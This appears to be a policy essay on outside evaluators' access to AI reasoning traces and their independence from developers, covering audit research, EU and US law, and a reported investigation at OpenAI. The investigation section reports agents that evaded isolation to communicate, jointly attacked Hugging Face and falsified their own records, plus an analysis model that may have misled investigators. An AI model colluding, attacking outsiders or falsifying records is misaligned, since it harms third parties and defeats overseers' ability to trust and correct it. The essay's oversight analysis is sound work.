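Evaluators should have deeper access when it takes more judgement to get from the records to the conclusion. A depression score is a number, so a table of scores was enough to check whether paroxetine worked. But someone had to choose a label for each suicidal act, and outsiders could question that choice only by reading the doctor's own words. Likewise, an evaluator can check a model's score on programming tasks from the result of each run and the scoring rule, but needs the raw traces behind the labels to check a developer's figure for how often the model deceives.

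Splitting a problem across several labels can also hide it. The 2001 article on Study 329 listed only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients, and Le Noury and colleagues point out that a problem affecting more than 10% could be left out if doctors recorded it under several names. Suppose a developer's monitor finds deceptive reasoning in 6% of runs and splits the cases equally among "overclaiming", "incomplete reporting" and "test exploitation". If the developer reports only categories above 5%, the evaluator will see none of these cases.

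The BMJ's *Clinical study reports should be available* (2018) argues that the debate over patients' data has overlooked the value of releasing protocols and analysis plans. Study 329 supports this, because its protocol revealed the switch to new outcomes. A developer should therefore give the evaluator dated copies of its original test plans along with the traces.

The evaluator needs a plan too, because anyone who reads thousands of traces looking for deception will find some passages that seem deceptive. Before opening the traces, the evaluator should write down how it will sample them, what will count as deception and how it will settle disagreements between readers. Where possible, readers shouldn't know which model or test condition produced a trace. Le Noury and colleagues submitted their plan to GSK, which approved it five weeks later. An AI evaluator would do better to leave a dated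 copy with a third party, since a developer that can reject the plan can influence what the evaluator looks for.

Evaluators can work with text they can read but not copy, though how much they learn depends on how access is set up. Le Noury's team read about 26 pages an hour. At 300 words a page, 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens would fill about 12,500 pages and take 480 hours at that pace, nearly twice the 250 hours needed at normal reading speed. Traces are easier to read than medical forms, so this is only a rough guide. Most of what slowed the team down was unrelated to protecting the data. A developer can keep the text on its own machines and still let evaluators search it, open several traces at once, run their own monitor, write notes and assign two people to the same trace.

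GSK also had reason to be cautious because the forms described the mental health of real teenagers. That concern often doesn't apply to AI evaluations, where most traces respond to prompts that the evaluator wrote. Privacy is a better argument for restricting stored traces from real users, though GSK did share the teenagers' records after removing their names.

Delayed access would do more damage in AI than in drug trials, because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas oseltamivir was still on the market after four and a half years of negotiation. Before testing starts, an evaluator therefore needs the right to read traces, because by the end of a long dispute few people would probably still be using the model.

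Le Noury and colleagues could answer doubts about their own bias by posting their data for anyone to check. An evaluator who reads traces in confidence can't post them, so a developer that disputes the evaluator's findings should let a second evaluator read the same traces.

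## Reducing the evaluator's dependence on the developer

An evaluator who can read every trace may still report less than they found if their income or their chance of testing the next model depends on the developer. Researchers have measured this kind of influence in drug trials, credit ratings and pollution audits. Most of that evidence concerns payment, but some AI evaluators take no fee and depend on developers in other ways.

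### How sponsors affect results

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* drew on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. The finding on side effects is the closest counterpart to an AI safety evaluation, but only four papers covered it and the estimate was too uncertain to be useful (1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

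The usual flaws in trial methods didn't explain the gap. Company-funded studies were better at hiding who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. An AI evaluation could likewise contain accurate figures and a summary that is more favorable than the figures justify.

One weakness of these comparisons is that companies may fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker rivals to test them against. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same combinations of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its drug Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug looked 49%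 more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker funded the trial or if an author had a declared tie to the maker, so the 49% reflects those ties as well as funding.

Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of it. In AI, the equivalent would be an evaluation that a developer ends or keeps private because the results are bad.

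Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict when the company that issues a bond also pays for its rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team. The first result is more relevant to AI evaluators because they often hope to work with the same developer again.

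### The Gujarat audit trial

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of them.

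The trial covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research, 233 of them entered a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
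- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

A 20% chance of being checked is a stronger deterrent than it may seem, because if the checks are independent, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping them all.

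Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each one's reports across the two. The new system therefore didn't work just by selecting more honest people.

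Factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A developer that adopted only the central pool, for instance, couldn't assume the same result. The researchers do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

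Pollution is also easier to check than deception. A second auditor can take another sample from the same pipe, but a second AI evaluator needs the original traces and may reasonably disagree with the first about what they mean. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so factories had a strong reason to respond to honest reports.

### METR's free credits

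METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Earlier, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said it was then open to donations from some of these employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR accepts free use of the companies' models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which pay for running models, while investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Its team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which use a lot of credits.

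Credits tempt an evaluator less than a fee would, because they can't pay salaries. But without them, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or analyse much less. It also uses free credits from developers for its general research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt more than one evaluation. To limit this dependence, an evaluator could agree on a fixed credit budget before each evaluation and pay for its other research itself.

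### Hope of future access

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on METR's evaluations of particular models. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. If the developer of a closed model decides not to invite an evaluator back, the evaluator cannot download the model instead.

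METR says its relationships with developers affect its work. During the Hugging Face investigation, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without permission, makes a similar admission. The companies couldn't veto the report, but METR let each company withdraw without public notice any time before it approved the release of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by the conclusions of both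 reports.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It is more worrying if a company can withdraw from an evaluation without disclosure, because Oostrom found that missing trials accounted for most of the sponsorship effect. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left after a bad result, readers could not have known.

### Evaluators that charge fees

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a different approach from METR's. Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and doesn't accept other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer don't take part in evaluating it. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with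 a stated social purpose.

These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular finding, but a developer can still reward favourable findings with another contract. Duflo and colleagues identify the hope of repeat business as a reason for auditors to slant their reports. METR is better protected from this pressure because it refuses fees, but both organisations still need access to the developer's next model.

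Fees help pay for work that donors might not cover. An evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. An evaluator that can't afford this may have to leave a dangerous ability untested.

### Shared staff and funders

A donation can also connect an evaluator to the AI industry if the donor has invested in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one METR board member was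 previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman judges these ties by METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the full details of a conflict. The test is a sensible one for public trust, but the ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. The direction of any bias is also less obvious than when a client pays the evaluator. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks might prefer alarming results, while donors with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring ones. Evaluators should therefore disclose in each report their major funders and any large AI investments those funders hold.

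Agreement between two evaluators is also weaker evidence when they depend on the same donor and hire from the same small group, because they may share assumptions and miss the same problem.

### Confidentiality

Evaluators need confidentiality rules to receive traces, but these rules make bias harder to detect. METR's confidentiality levels also cover funding and relationships with AI companies, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR shares its most sensitive model work only with the researchers involved, so colleagues who could challenge a lenient judgement may not know the evaluation exists.

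METR partly addresses this by promising to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It would also help to let one experienced colleague who has no contact with the developer read the evidence and the draft.

### The case for working inside the company

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, agrees with Apollo Research that outsiders need embedded evaluators to judge the risks of a company's internal use of AI. It recommends starting with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. Embedded evaluators can also work under the company's security controls instead of taking sensitive material away.

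METR's time at OpenAI is an example of what working on site can achieve. METR planned to spend two days there, but after it questioned how OpenAI had put together the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR thinks the broader data greatly strengthened its report. An evaluator who received a single batch of files might never have discovered what was missing.

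There is a strong argument for embedding evaluators in the company when they assess claims about training or internal use, since much of the evidence never leaves the company. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Whether closeness erodes independence

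Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. In the Gujarat trial, the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, which is partly reassuring. However, they spent only about three days a year at each factory, while Apollo Research's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. The trial can't show whether good incentives would outweigh that much daily contact.

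Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, jointly testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. The embedded team will now examine whether training encourages models to undermine their own controls. Apollo's experience should help the team find problems, but the team may be reluctant to criticise methods Apollo helped to develop or endorse. Someone who didn't take part in the joint work should review the team's findings.

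Job offers could be a larger risk for embedded evaluators, who work every day beside people who might hire them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that, during an evaluation, offers its evaluator a job at four times their salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, would miss this because its employment check doesn't cover pending offers. The check also leaves out recent employment and past consulting. An agreement could address job offers by banning job talks during the evaluation and for a set period afterwards.

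The comparison with nuclear power that Bak-Coleman sees behind the idea of embedding also has a weakness. Inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants work for the regulator, whereas Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI signed its own agreements with the four organisations in its first embedded programme.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says developers shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Some signatories lead organisations that could win embedded work, so they have an interest in seeing it spread, but the conditions would restrict those organisations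 too.

Embedding an evaluator at the developer is worth the risk to independence when the evidence can't leave the developer's premises. To limit that risk, the developer should also let a second evaluator, who isn't embedded and doesn't depend on the same funding, check a sample of the same evidence.

### Remedies in order of evidence

The remedies below are ordered from best to least supported. A randomised trial supports the first, and observational data support the second.

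| Remedy | Evidence | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, flat fees from a central pool, random rechecks and pay for accuracy, as a package | Duflo and colleagues found about 80% fewer false reports, and lower pollution | METR and Apollo still arrange evaluations with developers directly |
| Public registration before results are known | Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after journals required it, though other reforms happened at the same time | METR's 2026 pilot instead allowed companies to leave silently |
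| Random rechecks alone | Part of the Gujarat package, with no separate estimate | OpenAI has several embedded evaluators, but they don't necessarily check the same evidence |
| Funding from donors instead of developers | Removes the direct financial tie, but the studies above didn't test it in AI | METR |
| Disclosure, recusal and a ban on outcome-based pay | Plausible, with no measured effect in these studies | METR discloses remaining conflicts; Apollo uses recusal and bans outcome-based pay |
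| Certification and rotation alone | Gujarat's old system had both, and 29% of audits still contained a false report | Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors |

To adapt the Gujarat package, developers could pay into a common fund at a fixed rate. A body they don't control would then assign each evaluation to a qualified organisation at random. A second organisation would reread the raw traces from a random 20% of runs, and the fund would pay more to evaluators whose classifications this second reading confirmed. Both missed problems and false alarms should reduce the reward, because an evaluator who earned more for every problem found would have a reason to exaggerate.

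Few organisations have both the skills and the security to test frontier models, so assigning evaluators at random might keep selecting the same few. Evaluators would also still work with the same developers repeatedly, though a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by choosing another. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which could help until there are enough evaluators for random assignment to work well. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the industry in either direction, and in January 2026 they were still calling for urgent work on other payment models.

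Evaluators and developers could begin registration and rechecks without a new institution. Before testing, the evaluator could publish a dated notice naming the developer and the safety claim, or deposit it with a third party if the model is still secret. A deposited notice would become public on a fixed date, even if the developer had withdrawn from the evaluation. For the recheck, once the first evaluator had classified the runs, the developer would let a second evaluator choose some at random and read the same raw traces without seeing the first evaluator's classifications.

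## What laws, codes and company commitments entitle evaluators to see

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see a withheld trace, including when they want to recheck another evaluator's work. A law, a code or an earlier promise can make it harder for the developer to refuse. As of December 2026, evaluators' best written argument for reading traces is the European Union's code of practice, which lists traces among the things a developer should provide. US state laws require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but none of these laws mentions reasoning traces.

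### What the EU code provides

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, so an evaluator should first check whether the developer has signed the code's safety and security chapter.

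Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), "model evaluation teams" should get adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, logits (the scores behind token probabilities) and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Under the appendix, 20 business days is enough time for most risks and methods.

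Appendix 3.4 covers outside evaluators as well as in-house teams, though this is clear only when it is read with Appendix 3.5. Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model too, and to give them adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". An outside evaluator appointed under the code can therefore claim traces on the same terms as the developer's own staff.

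In the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, and "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the systemic risk. A developer therefore has to give evaluators the traces only when the evaluation needs them. Someone testing whether an attack can get prohibited cyber content out of a model may need only the outputs.

The argument for giving evaluators traces is much stronger when the evaluation concerns loss of control, one of four risks the code specifies. The code's definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise this risk during evaluations. The glossary lists reasoning traces "legible by evaluators" as one way to show that a result is valid. The encrypted copies that developers send to customers would not meet that description.

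The code doesn't specify whether a trace summary is enough, so a developer could argue that it is. But the glossary's example refers to traces that represent the model's "inner workings", and summaries can leave out a model's reasons, so an evaluator has good grounds to ask for the raw text.

### Exceptions and conditions

A developer can skip external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that it already understands well. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Smaller and cheaper versions of a model could qualify, but a new flagship rarely will, because developers usually release one to improve on the last.

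The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse because the developer makes the first judgement about who is qualified. Interested evaluators should answer such calls in writing so there is a record if the developer later reports that nobody suitable came forward.

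To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. Evaluators who need commercially confidential information must also agree to protect it. The code therefore deals with trade secrets mainly by placing obligations on the evaluator, which weakens a developer's argument for withholding traces as confidential. The developer may consider the security risks of deeper access, but it should address them with security measures. It may also have to run background checks on people who could access a model's unreleased weights, but reading a trace doesn't require that access.

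Evaluators must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The European Commission sets no threshold for dependence. One fee among many would probably not make an evaluator dependent, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to describe as independent.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the endpoint that showed traces lacked zero data retention. Appendix 3.5 is directly relevant because it bars a developer from undermining an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. But it doesn't stop the developer from making that permission a condition of seeing the traces, so an evaluator may still have to choose, as METR did, between traces and zero data retention.

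The two appendices cover tests of models, so they don't help someone investigating an incident or checking whether a company followed its own procedures. After a serious incident, the developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report should analyze the causes and describe the outputs that led to the incident, and the developer keeps the documentation for at least five years. The code gives outside evaluators no right to see the report or the stored traces, and they can't insist that a developer appoint them.

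### The Commission's power to demand access

The two appendices give evaluators no way to enforce access if a developer refuses it. Enforcement is up to the Commission, which can investigate whether a developer is meeting its duties under the Act.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

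The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, describes this access in more detail. Access can include model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a run. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The article on access doesn't mention traces, but if staff can read them, the Commission can ask to read them too. Modifying the system's state could plausibly cover steering and trace editing.

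The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what its evaluators looked at. Developers must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluators' work. That rule would be a good reason to reject a viewer like the one that slowed the reanalysis of Study 329. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates. As written, these powers are at least as strong as a drug inspector's right to copy trial records.

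A private evaluator benefits only if the Commission appoints it. When judging independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an evaluator, but many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with a developer. If the Commission applies the test strictly, it may struggle to find experts with enough experience.

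### State laws in the United States

Most duties in the state laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law or bill | Status | Role for outsiders | Mentions traces? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer describes how it uses them | No | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developer describes how it uses them | No | None required |
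| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Yearly independent audit | No | Not mentioned; auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" |
| New York A. 11636 | Bill introduced July 29, 2026 | Yearly independent verification | No | Regulator would set the level |

Under SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical requirements. A developer can meet these requirements without showing anyone a reasoning trace, and it doesn't have to disclose what its evaluators could not see. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations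 (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law required third-party audits, but the final version does not.

All three enacted laws require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports are a poor source for evaluators because developers have to give only a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and because the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

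Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first of them to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's old audit system and lacks the random assignment and rechecks of the new one.

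The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. Whether traces count as "reasonably necessary" may therefore depend on what the developer committed to in that framework. If the developer says there that it monitors traces for deception, the auditor can reasonably argue that checking this requires some of the traces and the monitor's alerts. The argument is much weaker if traces don't appear in the framework.

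The developer can restrict copying and note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. These conditions could make it impractical to read a large sample of traces unless the auditor can run a monitor there. The audit report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The developer can redact some material before publication, but the public may at least learn whether the auditor reviewed traces.

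The New York State Assembly's pending bill *A. 11636* (2026) is more promising because it would make the regulator specify, by July 2028, how much access developers must give to the people who verify their compliance. The regulator could then require raw traces without another law. It would also accredit verifiers and could temporarily bar their staff from taking jobs with developers.

California added a separate scheme in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that one new law sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. A news item posted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored one of the bills, describes the system as voluntary, so a developer that wants to keep its traces private can stay out of it.

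### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet gives outside evaluators a right to see traces. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party audits of frontier developers (MLex, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

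The SAFE AI Act would probably change access the most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. But independent organisations might gain little unless the government hired them or shared its findings. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so evaluators would keep their rights in Illinois.

### Company promises and evaluators' standards

Developers' general statements about outside testing leave them a lot of discretion. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use them "where appropriate". OpenAI's 2026 agreements to embed evaluators were more specific, as were the terms of METR's pilot with four developers. Other evaluators can cite these arrangements as precedents, but the arrangements don't entitle them to the same access.

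State law can make a company's promise more binding. In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. From 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An evaluator could therefore ask the developer to add a sentence to its framework such as "Outside evaluators testing for deception or sandbagging will receive raw reasoning traces." From 2028, auditors in Illinois could check whether the developer kept that promise.

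A $1 million penalty is a modest threat, equal to 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that these duties cover. The developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, so it would have to drop the promise in public.

Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for third-party evaluators. Following such guidance may help an evaluator show its competence. But neither this document nor the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 can oblige a developer to hand over traces unless the developer agrees to its terms.

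### Anthropic and the UK institute

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give UK AISI even access to its latest Claude model before release. The two had worked together before, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a year earlier Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes that work as voluntary.

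Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on September 1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that UK AISI did not get the model before launch, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way. Comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The UK's Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

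UK officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Without Anthropic's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether politics, security or a tight schedule explains the decision, though the US testing suggests that Anthropic had time to let outsiders examine the model.

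The break seems to have been short. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. But unlike the Commission, the institute had no power to set a deadline and threaten a fine, so it could not make Anthropic provide Mythos 5.1 or explain the refusal.

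## Writing the access agreement and checking the records handed over

When no law requires a developer to show its reasoning traces, an evaluator's rights depend on the access agreement. The most detailed public account of such an agreement in practice comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test that July, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, attacked the AI company Hugging Face together and falsified small parts of their own records. METR's report covers six days on site and roughly 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and it describes the terms of the agreement and their effects at length.

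### The questions in scope

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
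7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had proposed similar versions of the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Action logs could answer most of the third question, but the fourth depends on the traces.

The questions an evaluation excludes matter as much as those it covers. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. But by its own account, agents had communicated in similar ways during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13.

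A narrow scope was reasonable for a visit that both sides expected to last two days, but the developer shouldn't be able to keep evidence out of the report by choosing the dates. The agreement could say: "The evaluator may report finding relevant evidence outside the agreed period, even if it did not investigate that evidence."

The agreement should also restrict what the developer can claim about the evaluation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's and drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and was not asked to confirm anything in it, but a hurried reader could easily assume that METR had checked it.

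METR's next assessment at OpenAI will cover a whole training run instead of a list of questions. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This scope is better suited to finding unknown problems, because nobody has to guess what the evaluator will find.

### Time, rate limits and tools

Publication came 28 days after the agreement. METR spent six of those days on site and submitted its last full draft on August 19, so the final week went to redactions and edits. An agreement that allows "four weeks" without dividing them up could leave very little time for reading traces. It should set separate periods for access, analysis and the developer's review.

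Rate limits, which cap how much text a model can process per minute, can also use up the time. METR had AI agents read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. OpenAI first allowed 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one pass through them would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. METR ran twelve passes, to look for a different behaviour each time. Together they would have taken about 33 hours at the first limit, most of a two-day visit.

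The AI agents sped up the processing, but the investigators still had limited time to read the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and on its last visit METR didn't have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve passes. Some of the analysis was also wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

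METR's analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a problem. It had itself taken part in the incident and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. An agreement should let evaluators run another developer's model, or one of their own, on the premises of the developer being evaluated. It should also exempt the analysis model from safety filters. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with METR's work until OpenAI supplied a version of Sol without them.

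### The model version

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Giving METR the same access as OpenAI's employees would therefore not have helped.

METR could read what the agents had written, but it could not test its explanations by changing a trace or an instruction and rerunning the model. It also could not find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question the agreement excluded anyway.

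OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just taken part in an attack. But a developer could still restore an encrypted model in an isolated environment for a few agreed experiments. The agreement should specify the exact version under investigation, how long the developer will preserve it and whether the evaluator can query it. If queries are not allowed, the evaluator should be free to report that.

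### Who selects the records

On the first visit, METR started with about 80 transcripts OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received roughly 200 others, bringing the total to about 285. It did not receive the full record of the message board the agents had used until late on the last day. In its first draft, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. Such a search is likely to miss anything the developer doesn't yet know about. METR checked for missing transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found authors for only three of those.

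Three out of 15 is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 45%, so even this small sample showed that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the 15. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

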